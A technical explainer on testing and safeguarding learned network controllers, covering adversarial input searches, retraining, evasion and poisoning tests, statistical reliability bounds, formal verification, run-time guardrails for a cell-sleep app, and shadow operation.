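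A black-box search could be bad at finding worst cases, so Alizadeh and colleagues also ran LENS on demand pinning, where MetaOpt can calculate the largest gap. LENS reached the same gap without any model of the rule, but took longer. Within the same time budget, LENS found a gap 3.75 times as large as MetaEase did and 7.3 times as large as the best simple black-box method did. This is good evidence that the search works on a problem of that size. The evidence about language models is narrower, since it covers one network layout, one scheduling problem and one underlying model.

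### CCLab: learned controllers that held up better

In *CCLab*, Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search on six congestion controllers, which decide how fast a sender transmits. Two of them, Orca and Canopy, use machine learning, and the other four follow rules written by people. The test ran real controllers on Mahimahi, the emulator described earlier, while a trained adversary varied the link's bandwidth between 1 and 96 megabits per second.

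The adversary was meant to reduce utilisation, the share of the available bandwidth that the sender uses. But a sender that transmits less also shortens the queue, which benefits other traffic. In a first version, the adversary lengthened the queues of the learned controllers but lowered the utilisation of the hand-written ones, so the results could not be compared. Chen and colleagues then added a penalty to the adversary's reward whenever the queuing delay fell below its normal level. They measured each controller's loss against random bandwidth traces that obeyed the same limits.

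| Controller | Design | Utilisation on random traces | Lowest utilisation on adversarial traces | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy | Learned | 89.69% | 82.72% | 7 |
| Orca | Learned | 95.58% | 83.45% | 12 |
| TCP Vegas | Hand-written | 65.16% | 48.42% | 17 |
| TCP Illinois | Hand-written | 98.69% | 80.25% | 18 |
| Cubic | Hand-written | 94.50% | 75.68% | 19 |
| TCP LP | Hand-written | 85.58% | 55.95% | 30 |

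The learned controllers lost less, but the difference is smaller than it appears in the last column. TCP Illinois ended only about three points below both of them. TCP LP is designed to carry background traffic and give way at the first sign of a queue, so part of its 30-point loss is intended.

The learned controllers, Orca and Canopy, changed the amount of data in transit far more sharply than the others, and these changes followed the bandwidth more closely. Chen and colleagues had expected the learned controllers to do better because they would adjust their sending more smoothly. TCP LP did badly because it relies on delay, which reflects a queue that built up earlier. When bandwidth returned, the old queue still made the link look congested, so TCP LP sent too little to use the available bandwidth.

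Delay matters more to a caller than utilisation. Orca's queuing delay rose from 13 milliseconds on random traces to 62 on the trace designed to hurt it, while TCP Vegas kept its delay to 26 on that trace. A voice packet in the same queue as Orca's traffic would also wait 62 milliseconds. An operator that cares about calls should run the search again with delay as the target.

### Why both results can be true

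LENS compares a learned system with the best possible decision, and CCLab compares learned systems with hand-written ones. A controller can beat every older rule and still leave a large gap to the best possible decision. Hand-written routers have large gaps too, and MetaOpt found one of 33.9% for demand pinning. MetaOpt used a different network and different limits on demand, so this figure can't be used to rank demand pinning against LMTE. It does show that replacing LMTE with a simple rule would not necessarily make the network safer.

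The two tasks also differ in how quickly a system can recover from a bad decision. A congestion controller gets feedback on its last decision almost immediately and can correct it. LMTE sets routes for the whole network at once, and a bad decision usually lasts until the next round of routing, minutes later. LENS also had more freedom in its search than CCLab's adversary, which chose one number at each step. LENS could change the demand between every pair of sites, which is 132 numbers in a network of 12 sites.

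Training probably matters too. Canopy's designers built mathematical checks of its behaviour into its training. LMTE learned from tables generated by a single formula, in which the largest sites exchange the most traffic, so its training did little to prepare it for unusual patterns.

Neither result transfers directly to the cell-sleep app. The app receives new measurements every few minutes, like a router, and can correct an overloaded cell. But it gets no feedback from a phone that has lost its last cell, so the search will probably find nights when phones lose coverage, even if the app handles ordinary congestion well.

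### Bugs in the Linux kernel

Ahmed and colleagues built AdvNet, which uses a genetic algorithm to search for network conditions that cause problems. It keeps the conditions that caused the most problems, combines parts of them, changes a few values at random and tests the new conditions. It runs real software, including the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. The team used it to test 27 implementations of the protocols that carry internet data.

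In the largest experiment, the team compared 17 Linux protocols in pairs, once for speed alone and once for a mixture of speed and delay. In 448 of the 544 comparisons, AdvNet found conditions in which the protocol under test did worse than the other. Each comparison took two hours, for a total running time of about 45 days.

The most useful findings were programming errors. In one case, AdvNet kept the delay on a link high for about a second and then suddenly lowered it, so packets sent later overtook earlier ones. The sender, which used the BBR protocol, treated a packet as lost and resent it. When both copies arrived, the receiver's kernel mishandled its count of received packets and kept requesting data it already had, until the sender stopped. AdvNet could not reproduce this error on a newer kernel.

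In another case, a connection worked normally for 40 to 80 seconds, then began to send one packet at a time and did not recover before the test ended. The BBR developers confirmed that these conditions were a problem for their software. AdvNet also found conditions in which all four Linux protocols that can use two links at once performed worse with two links than with one.

All of these protocols are hand-written, so systems without AI need such searches too. The search was meant to find slow connections, but it also found connections that stopped. A caller whose connection stops loses service, which is worse than the degraded service that an average speed describes. Engineers who run a search on a network app should therefore inspect the worst cases by hand, as Ahmed and colleagues did, and not just record the size of the gap.

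AdvNet also accounts for luck. Two runs under the same conditions can give different scores because of small timing differences, so the highest score among hundreds of candidates is usually too high, and a repeat test gives a smaller gap. AdvNet reserves the last tenth of its time to repeat the 25 most promising candidates, discarding the weaker half after each round. An operator should repeat any bad night in the same way before sending an app back to the supplier.

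Searches also need a fast model of the network. A search over 500 eight-hour nights would take seven years at the speed of the detailed digital twin by Zhang and colleagues. For the cell-sleep app, the search could run on a coarse simulator, and an emulator could then repeat the worst few nights with real software.

### Training on the inputs found

Engineers can often repair a hand-written rule once they understand why it failed, as with demand pinning. For a learned system, the usual repair is adversarial retraining, which adds the bad inputs to the training data. Chen and colleagues retrained Orca with one adversarial trace in every five training traces. Its utilisation on the adversarial trace rose from 85.49% to 91.66%, and its queuing delay fell slightly.

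The proportion of adversarial traces made a large difference.

| Share of adversarial traces in retraining | Utilisation on random traces | Utilisation on the adversarial trace |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Orca) | 95.58% | 85.49% |
| 10% | 82.32% | 80.11% |
| 20% | 90.82% | 91.66% |
| 50% | 69.59% | 88.74% |
| 80% | 33.72% | 90.35% |
| 100% | 34.15% | 57.23% |

At 80%, Orca handled the adversarial trace well but used only a third of the bandwidth on random ones. At 10% it did worse on both, so even a little retraining can reduce performance. For random traces at the 20% setting, another table in the same paper gives 94.65% instead of 90.82%, which suggests that the results vary between tests. Even at that setting, queuing delay on a separate set of simulated traces rose from 14 to 21 milliseconds.

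Chen and colleagues do not report a new search against the retrained Orca, which may have learned to handle one kind of bad trace and acquired a different weakness. A fair test of a repair would run the search again from the beginning, with the same budget, and compare the largest gaps found before and after the repair. As with other test scenarios, the operator should withhold some of the bad inputs from the supplier.

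### When is an input too unlikely to matter?

A supplier can dismiss almost any adversarial edge case as unrealistic, and is sometimes right. In an early version of CCLab, the adversary switched the bandwidth between 1 and 96 megabits per second from one step to the next. Any controller would do badly on such a link, so a tester learns little about Orca from the result. Chen and colleagues then limited the average change over a short period to 48 megabits per second per step, which is still half of the range. The bandwidth of a fixed cable would hardly ever change this much, but a phone's might when it moves behind a building.

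Realistic limits on the search cut LMTE's largest gap from 57.51% to 15.4%, but limits do not always help this much. When Namyar and colleagues restricted demand pinning to realistic traffic, in which few pairs of sites communicate, the gap shrank by less than 1%. An operator therefore has to run the search with limits rather than assume that they will remove the worst cases.

Ahmed and colleagues argue for testing under conditions that no current network shows, because basic protocols have to work in many places for many years, and because a very large gap often reveals an error that could also appear under milder conditions. However, engineers may spend time on events that never happen, and the Orca figures show that a repair for rare conditions can worsen performance under ordinary ones. For speed and energy use, it makes sense to concentrate on inputs close to those in the operator's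 records.

Past peak demand is a poor upper limit when searching for worst cases in emergency calling, because it would exclude the cases that matter most. LENS kept total demand below the highest value in the training data. But people make many emergency calls during floods, fires and large accidents, when traffic may well exceed past peaks and some links have failed.

Whether an input counts as unlikely also depends on how many copies of the system are running. An input that each cell receives once in ten years occurs daily in a large network, but a single central router would still receive it only once in ten years. XPlain's regions could help operators estimate how often bad inputs occur, because an operator can count how many nights in its records fall inside a region. A single bad input will almost never recur exactly, so an operator cannot estimate its frequency this way.

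Suppliers benefit from narrow limits, which keep the reported gap small, while researchers benefit from wide ones, because a large gap makes a better paper. The team responsible for emergency calls should therefore set the limits for the cell-sleep app, before anyone runs the search. It could reasonably use two sets. The app must never remove an address's last usable cell under the first set, which covers anything the equipment can physically do. It must also meet its targets for speed and energy under the second set, which covers past records plus a margin, such as 50% more load than the busiest night.

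### When someone causes the failure on purpose

An attacker can make a rare input common. If a certain pattern of load readings makes the cell-sleep app switch off the wrong cell, an attacker who can produce that pattern can cause the failure at will, however rarely the pattern occurs naturally.

ETSI's *Security aspects of using AI/ML techniques in telecom sector* (2025) uses attack categories from NIST, the US standards institute. Evasion alters the data a working model receives, so that its output is wrong. Poisoning alters the training data, so that the model learns the wrong thing. A supply-chain attack changes the data, the model or its software before the operator installs the model. For the cell-sleep app, evasion could make a busy cell look idle, and poisoning could label harmful nights as harmless. The document is a technical report, so operators do not have to follow it.

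Network apps are vulnerable because they depend on measurements from many sources. In an O-RAN controller, apps from several suppliers may also share stored measurements, so a fault or an intruder in one app could affect another's decisions.

A test for evasion starts with a written statement of what the attacker can change. For example, the attacker might be able to falsify one base station's load reports by up to 20%, but have no access to the coverage map. The testers leave the app unchanged and search for the false reports that make the most addresses lose their last usable cell. They then repeat the search with two base stations and with three. The operator learns how many base stations an attacker would have to control before a caller loses coverage, which is easier to act on than a fall in the model's accuracy.

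Chen and colleagues ran a test of this kind on congestion controllers. Their adversary falsified one measurement, the shortest round-trip time of a packet, while the link itself behaved normally. The table shows how many percentage points of utilisation each controller lost.

| Controller | Design | Loss with errors of up to 5% | Loss with errors of up to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy | Learned | 0.1 | 2.6 |
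| Orca | Learned | 0.9 | 7.7 |
| TCP Vegas | Hand-written | 0.1 | 10.6 |
| BBR | Hand-written | 4.5 | 14.7 |

Small errors did little harm except to BBR. Chen and colleagues regard 5% as realistic measurement noise and 50% as a stress test, not as a model of a typical attacker. When they tried random errors within the same range as the adversary's, Orca's utilisation was about 84%, slightly above its normal 81%. The adversary reduced it to about 74%. A supplier that tests its app only with random noise could therefore conclude that the app tolerates false measurements when it does not.

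These figures come from senders on an emulated link, so they do not predict how an xApp would respond to false load reports. The same test design can be used for xApps, and an operator can require it in a contract.

Poisoning needs a different test, because the damage happens before the app runs. Testers train one copy of the model on clean data and another on data in which they have altered a small, known share of the records. They then compare the two copies cell by cell, since an attack on one valley might hardly change the average score. ETSI notes that networks are critical infrastructure and that new models may need a separate test bed for training and evaluation. This test requires one, because a deliberately corrupted model must never reach a live controller.

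Defences have drawbacks that a test should measure along with their benefits. Canopy, which is trained with mathematical checks, lost about a third as much utilisation as Orca when the errors reached 50%. But its queuing delay without an attack was 19 milliseconds, compared with Orca's 4. The two controllers differ in other ways, so the checks may not fully explain either difference. Retraining improved Orca against difficult bandwidth traces, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether it also helped against false measurements.

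For the cell-sleep app, a simple defence would compare each cell's load report with an independent count of its phones from the core network, and keep the cell awake if the two disagree. The test should record how many addresses this protects and how much energy false alarms waste. It should also let the adversary train against the defended app, because a defence that stops the old attack may fail once the attacker adapts.

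The most dependable protection is to ensure that the most important rules do not depend on data an attacker can easily change. The ban on switching off coverage cells, for example, needs only a fixed list of those cells. False load reports cannot alter that list, and the operator can check it for changes every time the app starts.

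## How test results become a safety bound

With a fixed list of coverage cells, an operator can rule out one command completely. For most of what the cell-sleep app does, the operator can only report how often or how badly the app failed in tests. How such results can be turned into a safety bound (a stated limit on how often or how badly a system fails) depends on the test method and conditions.

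### What each method can claim

| Method | What it limits | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | How often the app fails, at a stated confidence | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 test calls fail | Conditions that the sample did not include |
| Adversarial search | The worst case, from below | On the worst night found, 40 addresses lose coverage | Worse nights that the search missed |
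| Formal verification | The worst case, from above | No valid input makes more than 60 addresses lose coverage | Anything missing from the mathematical model |

The worst traffic that LENS found for LMTE, for example, shows only that LMTE's true worst case is at least that bad. A search that finds no failure sets no useful limit, because a better search might find one. If both examples in the table came from the same app, its worst night would leave between 40 and 60 addresses without coverage. Neither figure measures how often such a night would happen, so that has to be estimated by sampling.

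### Counting calls that connect

Suppose that every test call fails with the same probability p, and that one call's result has no effect on another's. The chance that n calls all connect is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual limit is the value of p at which a test without failures would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, fewer than 5% of such tests would finish without a failure. Statisticians call 3/n a 95% confidence limit. It doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 3/n, since that chance also depends on what the operator knew before the test.

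The canary gate for the cell-sleep app requires 200 test calls. If all of them connect, the operator can claim only that fewer than 1.5% of such calls fail. To show that fewer than one in 100,000 fail, the operator needs about 300,000 calls without a failure. An automatic test phone placing a call every ten seconds would take 35 days to make them. A failure rate of one in 100,000 would still allow up to 146 failed calls a year among Australia's 14.6 million.

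One failed call raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a test that allows one failure needs about 474,000 calls to support the same claim. The operator should choose the number of calls and permitted failures in advance. A team that keeps extending a test until the results look acceptable can no longer claim 95% confidence.

### Calls from the same cell

Real calls are not independent. Two calls through the same cell share its antenna, its software and the hill behind it, so if one fails the other is more likely to fail too. Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several people in one household, and they correct for it by calculating an effective sample size:

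effective calls = total calls / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of calls in each cell, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two calls in the same cell. For rare failures, ρ is roughly the chance that a second call fails if the first one did.

Suppose a test includes 300 calls in each of 1,000 cells, and calls in the same cell have a correlation of 0.01. The number of calls is then divided by 1 + 299 × 0.01 = 3.99, so the 300,000 calls are equivalent to about 75,000 independent ones. This raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1 to 4 failures per 100,000 calls.

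Spreading the calls over more cells recovers most of the loss. With 30 calls in each of 10,000 cells, the divisor is only 1.29 and the limit is about 1.3 in 100,000. Calling from more places is therefore a better use of staff time than making more calls from the same ones.

A correlation of 0.01 may be far too low for the faults that matter most. If a configuration error in a cell blocks every emergency call, ρ is 1, and 300 calls through that cell provide no more evidence than one. The 1,000 cells then support a limit of only 3 in 1,000. Some faults, such as a clock error, would affect every cell that the app controls, so 300,000 calls on a single night amount to one test of the clock.

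The operator cannot estimate the correlation from a test without failures, so it has to assume a value, perhaps based on records of dropped ordinary calls, and state that value with the bound. If the assumption is doubtful, counting cells or nights is safer than counting calls.

### Using what the operator already knows

Laboratory results could reduce the number of live calls needed, if the operator had a sound way to count those results as evidence. Bayesian methods start with a prior, a statement of how likely each failure rate seems before the test, and update it with the results. However, an optimistic prior produces an optimistic answer. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes conservative Bayesian inference, which avoids choosing a single prior. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the least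 favourable result that any prior consistent with those beliefs could give.

Suppose laboratory evidence justifies 90% confidence that the app fails on no more than 1 call in 100,000, and the operator wants 95% confidence in a limit of 4 in 100,000. The most pessimistic prior puts the 90% exactly at 1 in 100,000 and the other 10% just above 4 in 100,000. After n independent calls without failure, confidence in the limit is at least:

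0.9 × (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ / [0.9 × (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ + 0.1 × (1 − 0.00004)ⁿ]

This reaches 95% after about 25,000 calls, compared with 75,000 without the laboratory evidence. But the reduction depends entirely on the 90% figure, which could easily be too high if the simulations used the wrong coverage map.

An operator may care more about whether the next month will pass without a failed call than about the failure rate. On a national network handling 40,000 calls a day, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 gives about a 67% chance of a day without a failure, but almost no chance of a month without one. Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive worst-case probabilities for claims of failure-free operation over a future period in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*.

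### Sampling rare failures

Some failures need conditions so unusual that ordinary sampling would take years to find them, even in simulation. Importance sampling makes those conditions common in the test and then corrects for having done so:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × Σᵢ fᵢ × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Each xᵢ is one of N simulated nights, and fᵢ is 1 if the app fails on that night and 0 otherwise. Such a night has probability p(xᵢ) in reality and q(xᵢ) in the test.

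Suppose a neighbouring cell fails on one night in 1,000, and testers make it fail on half of 10,000 simulated nights. Each night with a cell failure then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If 50 of those nights leave an address without coverage, and no other night does, the estimated rate of coverage loss is 50 × 0.002/10,000, or one night in 100,000. Ordinary sampling would need about five million simulated nights to find 50 coverage losses.

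The weights are only as accurate as the operator's records. If neighbours actually fail on one night in 200, the true rate is five times the estimate. Adversarial search avoids this problem because it does not use frequencies, but it therefore cannot produce a rate.

Testers also have to choose which conditions to make more common in their tests. According to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), the ideal choice would give an exact answer, but finding it requires knowing the failure rate that the testers want to estimate. Practical methods therefore approximate the ideal choice, and they can start from failures that a search has already found. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023), which is about certifying systems for aviation, trains a lightweight stand-in model to predict which inputs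 will cause failures, then uses those predictions to choose which compute-intensive simulations to run next.

In the cell-sleep app, a fault may matter only at a particular moment, such as just after a cell has gone to sleep. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) describes a method that changes the sampling with the state of the system, so a fault can become more likely at the moment when it would do most harm. On four systems that make decisions in sequence, the method's estimates were more accurate than those from ordinary sampling and earlier importance sampling.

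All of these methods can miss a failure without warning. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) notes that some black-box methods can badly underestimate a rare failure rate while their diagnostics look normal. In the example above, suppose that a clock error also removes coverage and happens on one night in 10,000. The true rate would be about 11 nights in 100,000. But if the testers left clock errors at their natural frequency, 10,000 simulated nights would have a 37% chance of containing none. In that case, the estimate would still be one in 100,000, with a small margin of error. Running the engineers' list of scenarios through the same simulator is a useful check, because any scenario that fails but never appeared in the sample shows that the estimate is incomplete.

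### What a retrained model does to the bound

A retrained model has made no test calls, so its count starts again at zero. If a supplier retrains the cell-sleep app every month and the test takes 35 days, each version will be out of date before its test ends.

The operator can reuse some of the old evidence if it can show how much the two versions differ. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) refers to conservative methods that support a claim about a replacement system when there is evidence that it improves on the old one. A simpler calculation shows why comparison helps. Where both versions make the same decision in the same situation, the new one can fail only where the old one would have failed. Therefore:

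p_new ≤ p_old + d × r

Here p_old and p_new are the failure rates per decision, d is the share of decisions on which the versions differ, and r is the new version's failure rate on those decisions.

Suppose tests have put an upper limit of 1 in 100,000 on p_old, and the versions differ on one decision in 1,000. Without further tests, r could be as high as 1, and the new limit would be about 100 times worse than the old one. But the operator can focus its testing on the decisions that changed. If 3,000 independent tests of them show no failure, r is below 1 in 1,000 and the new limit is 1.1 in 100,000. The limits on p_old and r each have a 5% chance of being wrong, so the new limit has 90% confidence.

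If an app controls a network, the operator needs a simulator as well as old records for this calculation. When the new version makes a different decision, it changes the measurements that follow, so replaying the old records cannot show what it would do next. The simulator has to supply those later steps. The formula also assumes that the network has not changed since the old test.

### Proving a property of a learned controller

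Formal verification checks a range of inputs at once. The simplest method for a neural network is to calculate with intervals. Suppose one neuron computes 2x − y, where x lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.3. The output must then lie between 0.5 and 1.1. If the output is required to be positive, this calculation proves that it is for every input in those ranges. A program can repeat the step for every neuron, layer by layer, until it has a range for the network's final output.

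The calculated range always contains every possible output, but it may also include values that can't occur. If x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, although the answer is always zero. A proof by this method is therefore reliable, but a failed proof doesn't show that the controller breaks the rule. Splitting the inputs into smaller ranges reduces the excess but takes more computing time.

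Congestion control has been an early subject for such methods, partly because its algorithms have often behaved well in simulation but unexpectedly on real internet paths. *Toward Formally Verifying Congestion Control Behavior* (Arun, Arashloo and colleagues, 2021) presents a verification tool built for that reason. For a learned controller, however, a verifier that returns only "yes" or "no" gives engineers little help, because after a "no" they have to train another controller and hope that it does better.

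Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *C3*, made the verifier part of the training. They later renamed their method *Canopy*, the name under which Chen and colleagues tested it with an adversary. It starts from Orca, in which the conventional algorithm Cubic proposes a congestion window (the amount of data that may be in transit) and a neural network adjusts it. Canopy trains this network to satisfy one of two properties:

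- The performance property has two parts. When recent queuing delays have all been in the top quarter of their range, the window must not grow, and when they have all been in the bottom quarter, it must not shrink.
- The robustness property requires that an error of up to 5% in the measured delay change the window by no more than 1%.

At each training step, the verifier divides the relevant range of delays into five parts and calculates the range of possible windows for each. It then scores how much of each range satisfies the property. An output range that lies entirely within the permitted range scores 1, one that lies entirely outside scores 0, and one that is half inside scores 0.5. Training combines this score with Orca's usual reward for high speed and low delay:

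total reward = 0.75 × usual reward + 0.25 × verifier's score

The controller can therefore improve gradually, even without a complete proof. When Yang and colleagues trained Orca with only its usual reward, its verifier score fell as its performance rose, which suggests that ordinary training made its worst-case behavior worse.

They tested both controllers on 18 artificial patterns of changing bandwidth and four recorded from real networks. For these tests they divided the delays into 50 parts and counted a step as certified only if the proof succeeded for all 50.

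| Property | Steps certified for Canopy | Comparison with Orca |
|---|---|---|
| Window does not grow at high delay | 50% to 66% | 2.2 to 3.6 times as many |
| Window does not shrink at low delay | 62% to 71% | 1.8 to 6.5 times as many |
| Small measurement errors have little effect | 44% to 70% | Orca: under 5% |

The ranges cover different kinds of link. With random errors of up to 5% in the measured delay, Orca lost up to 18% of its utilisation and Canopy at most 2%. Canopy trained for the performance property also had shorter queues, and its 95th-percentile delay on links with large buffers was 29% to 78% lower than Orca's. On the most variable of these links, Canopy used 7.5% less of the bandwidth than Orca. Canopy trained at about a fifth of Orca's speed.

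The results are a clear improvement, but Canopy still lacked a proof for roughly a third to a half of its steps. Some of those steps may have been safe, but the method cannot show which. Each certificate also covers a range of delays but holds the other measurements at the values observed at that moment, so it doesn't cover every state of the network.

The properties are weak safety requirements. A controller that never changed its window would satisfy both parts of the performance property, even if the window were far too large and every voice packet waited in a long queue. Canopy doesn't support properties such as a guarantee that a queue will eventually drain. To prove one, a verifier has to follow a sequence of decisions and their effects, which requires a model of the network as well as the controller.

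For the cell-sleep app, a proof about one command would be easier and more useful. Engineers could add a short piece of ordinary code that checks the model's output and rejects any command to switch off a coverage cell. They could then prove that this code works for every possible output. The proof would hold however often the supplier retrained the model. It would not show that the list of coverage cells is correct, or that a base station carries out the command it receives.

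### Limits while the app is running

A complete bound for the app might read: "With version 4.2 and its guardrail running, fewer than 4 in 100,000 test calls fail, at 95% confidence, on nights when each cell has at most one failed neighbour, assuming a correlation of 0.01 within cells." If two neighbours fail, the bound no longer applies, even if the app still works. Run-time limits are checks and restrictions that keep a system within the conditions it was tested in, or take control away from it when it leaves them.

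The most direct limit is on the inputs. If the tests covered loads of up to 80% and measurements up to five minutes old, the operator can hand control to a simpler method whenever a reading falls outside either range. Checking each reading separately can still miss untested combinations, such as three neighbouring cells whose loads are each ordinary but were never tested together.

An action limit restricts what the app can do, whatever its inputs. Orca's neural network can set the window only between a quarter of Cubic's proposal and four times that proposal. This prevents extreme decisions, but a limit wide enough to be useful can also allow harm. In one of the tests by Yang and colleagues, Cubic raised its proposed window above 100 packets, and Orca repeatedly cut it to below 50 even though the link had spare capacity. All of those cuts could have been within the limit. For the cell-sleep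 app, an operator could allow only one cell in any group of neighbours to go to sleep per round. That would prevent the overload that occurs when two cells rely on the same neighbour, but it would save energy more slowly.

A guardrail inspects each decision before it takes effect, so it can take into account the situation as well as the action. The rate of harmful actions in the network is h × m, where h is the rate at which the app proposes harmful actions and m is the share of those that the guardrail misses. If one proposal in 10,000 is harmful and the guardrail misses one harmful proposal in 100, then one proposal in a million leads to a harmful action in the network.

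The operator has to measure m on the harmful actions that the app actually proposes. If the app and the guardrail use the same wrong coverage map, the guardrail may catch 99% of harmful proposals but miss every one that affects the house behind the hill.

### Ericsson author's proposal for graded checks

Checking every decision thoroughly would be slow and expensive. In *Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks* (July 2026), Sharma, who works at the network equipment vendor Ericsson, proposed checking riskier decisions more thoroughly. The proposed guardrail scores each decision on how much of the network it affects, the type of action, the importance of the service, the app's autonomy, how easily staff can reverse the action, and whether the app has recently made similar or contradictory decisions.

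| Score | Level | Check before the action |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Low | None; the system carries out the action and records it |
| 5–8 | Medium | The action must be within ranges set by the operator |
| 9–12 | High | One independent validator must agree |
| 13 or more | Critical | Two of three validators must agree, or all three for emergency services |

A validator can be a different AI model, a set of rules or a lookup of the network's current state. In Sharma's example, an energy-saving rApp proposes to switch off a cell that has no traffic but provides the only emergency coverage in its area. One validator approves the action because the load is zero. A second rejects it because the area would lose emergency coverage, and a third because it would break a minimum coverage requirement. The guardrail blocks the command and notifies the operator.

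The action in this example only just reaches the critical level. With Sharma's default weights, it scores 1 for affecting a single cell, 3 for switching it off, 6 for involving an emergency service, 2 for coming from a fully autonomous app and 1 for a delay in reversing the action. The total is 13, which is exactly the threshold. If the operator had classed the same app as supervised, the total would have been 12 and one validator would have been enough. If that validator had been the one that looked at load, the cell would have been switched off.

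The same scores could delay a command that restores coverage. Waking an emergency cell would score about 11, which requires a validator's agreement. If the cell had gone to sleep moments earlier, the guardrail could treat the reversal as an oscillation and add 3 points. All three validators would then have to agree to wake a cell whose neighbour had just failed. Operators can change the weights and write separate rules for each type of action, and they should do so for wake-up commands.

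A missing validator or range can also weaken the checks. If the operator has no sufficiently different validator, a high-level action needs to pass only the medium-level range check, and that check counts as passed if nobody has set a range. Elsewhere, Sharma requires the guardrail to refer high-level actions to staff when no validator is available. A standard based on the proposal would need to choose between these rules, preferably requiring referral.

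Sharma assessed the proposal only by comparing its features with known attacks and with the requirements of the EU's AI Act. The paper includes no empirical evaluation, so it has no measurements of how many harmful decisions the guardrail would stop or how long its checks would take.

### A simulated test of a verifier

*Agentic AI for Ultra-Modern Networks* (Singh, Bhat and colleagues, October 2025) reports a small experiment that simulated two neighbouring cells with 200 phones. Up to 90 more phones then joined cell A, and an AI model proposed moving some of that cell's users to cell B. Just before the move, the team cut cell B's capacity by 40%, as a partial equipment failure might, and raised its load. The model's training had not included such a failure.

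In one version, the network carried out the model's proposed move directly. In the other, a verifier first simulated the move using current measurements, checked the result against safety limits such as a maximum load of 85% on cell B, and blocked the move.

Without the verifier, throughput in cell A rose by 20.9%, from 59.9 to 72.4 megabits per second. But cell B's average load rose from 41% to 59%, its throughput fell sharply and its signal quality worsened. With the verifier, cell A stayed congested and cell B received no extra users.

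It is unclear whether the verifier was right to block the move. When the move went ahead, cell B's load was below 66.3% 95% of the time, well under the 85% limit. The failure the team introduced had already added 15 percentage points to the load, so most of the rise may have come from the failure rather than the extra users. The verifier's simulation may have overestimated the load, or it may have applied another limit, such as signal quality. Singh and colleagues report a single run, which shows that a verifier can block a proposal, but not how often it would block the right ones.

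### False alarms, delay and faults in the guardrail

Harmful proposals should be rare, so most of what even an accurate guardrail blocks will be harmless. Suppose an app makes a million proposals a day across a large network, of which 100 are harmful. A guardrail that catches 99% of harmful proposals and wrongly blocks 1% of the others will block 99 harmful proposals and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one in 100 blocked proposals will be harmful. Staff who had to review them all would probably start approving them without looking, including the harmful ones.

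A false alarm matters much less if the safe response is automatic. When the guardrail wrongly stops the cell-sleep app from switching off a cell, the cell stays awake and wastes a little electricity. No one has to review the decision that night, and engineers can look for patterns in the records later. But wrongly stopping a wake-up command could leave a caller without coverage. The guardrail should therefore be strict about sleep commands and let wake-up commands through, unless a technician has locked the transmitter to work on the antenna.

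Checks also take time, and a fast control loop may not have enough. For xApps, Sharma proposes checking each action only against a local list of permitted ranges and sending anything else to the slower controller for a full check. The search for contradictory decisions would run after the action, so it could warn staff but not prevent the harm. This is a reasonable compromise for traffic steering, but an operator should not put a decision that could leave someone without a cell in a loop too fast to check it.

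The network can also change while validators are checking a command. If they take ten seconds to approve a sleep command and a neighbour fails during that time, the approval is out of date. Immediately before switching off, the base station should quickly check again that the neighbour is working. Testers need to measure how long the whole loop takes with the guardrail running, because an app that meets its time limit alone may miss it once the guardrail is added.

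The guardrail is also software, so it can crash, use old data or contain a wrong rule. Its designers have to decide what happens when it stops responding. For the cell-sleep app, the system should refuse new sleep commands but still accept wake-up commands. An operator can test this by stopping the guardrail during a busy simulated night.

Testers can measure the guardrail's miss rate quickly by injecting harmful proposals instead of waiting for the app to make them. If the guardrail blocks all of 300 independent harmful proposals, its miss rate for proposals of that kind is below 1% at 95% confidence. The proposals should include cases where the coverage map is wrong, and the correct answers for those cases should come from on-site measurements. Otherwise the test will contain the same error as the guardrail.

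When a guardrail stops an app repeatedly, or the app's inputs leave the tested range, a fallback controller takes over. For congestion control this could be Cubic, and for energy saving it could be a rule that keeps every cell on. Familiar methods are easier to understand, but Cubic lost more utilisation than Orca in the adversarial tests by Chen and colleagues. A fallback controller takes over mostly in difficult conditions, so a good record in ordinary conditions is weak evidence that it will work when needed. The operator should test it in the conditions that trigger the switch.

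The change of control needs its own test. If the fallback controller takes over when the load exceeds 80%, it will wake more cells and soon bring the load back below 80%. The app could then take over again, put the cells back to sleep and start another cycle. Keeping the fallback controller in charge for a minimum time prevents this. For the cell-sleep app, that time could be the rest of the night, because the only drawback is higher electricity use.

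## Shadow operation and field trials

Guardrails and fallback controllers limit the harm an app can do, but an operator still has to learn how the app behaves on the operator's own network. The operator first runs the app in shadow mode, which uses live measurements without putting callers at risk. In a field trial, the app then controls some cells, and the operator estimates what would have happened without it. That estimate can easily be wrong, because phones switch between neighbouring cells and traffic changes from night to night.

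### What shadow mode can measure

The simplest measure is how often the app and the controller in charge disagree. The cell-sleep app makes 2,688 proposals per cell in 28 days, or 53,760 for 20 cells. If it agrees with the current sleep rule on 98% of them, about 1,075 disagreements remain, few enough for engineers to examine. They can start with the cases where the app would have switched off a cell that the rule kept on, because the opposite cases would mostly just waste energy.

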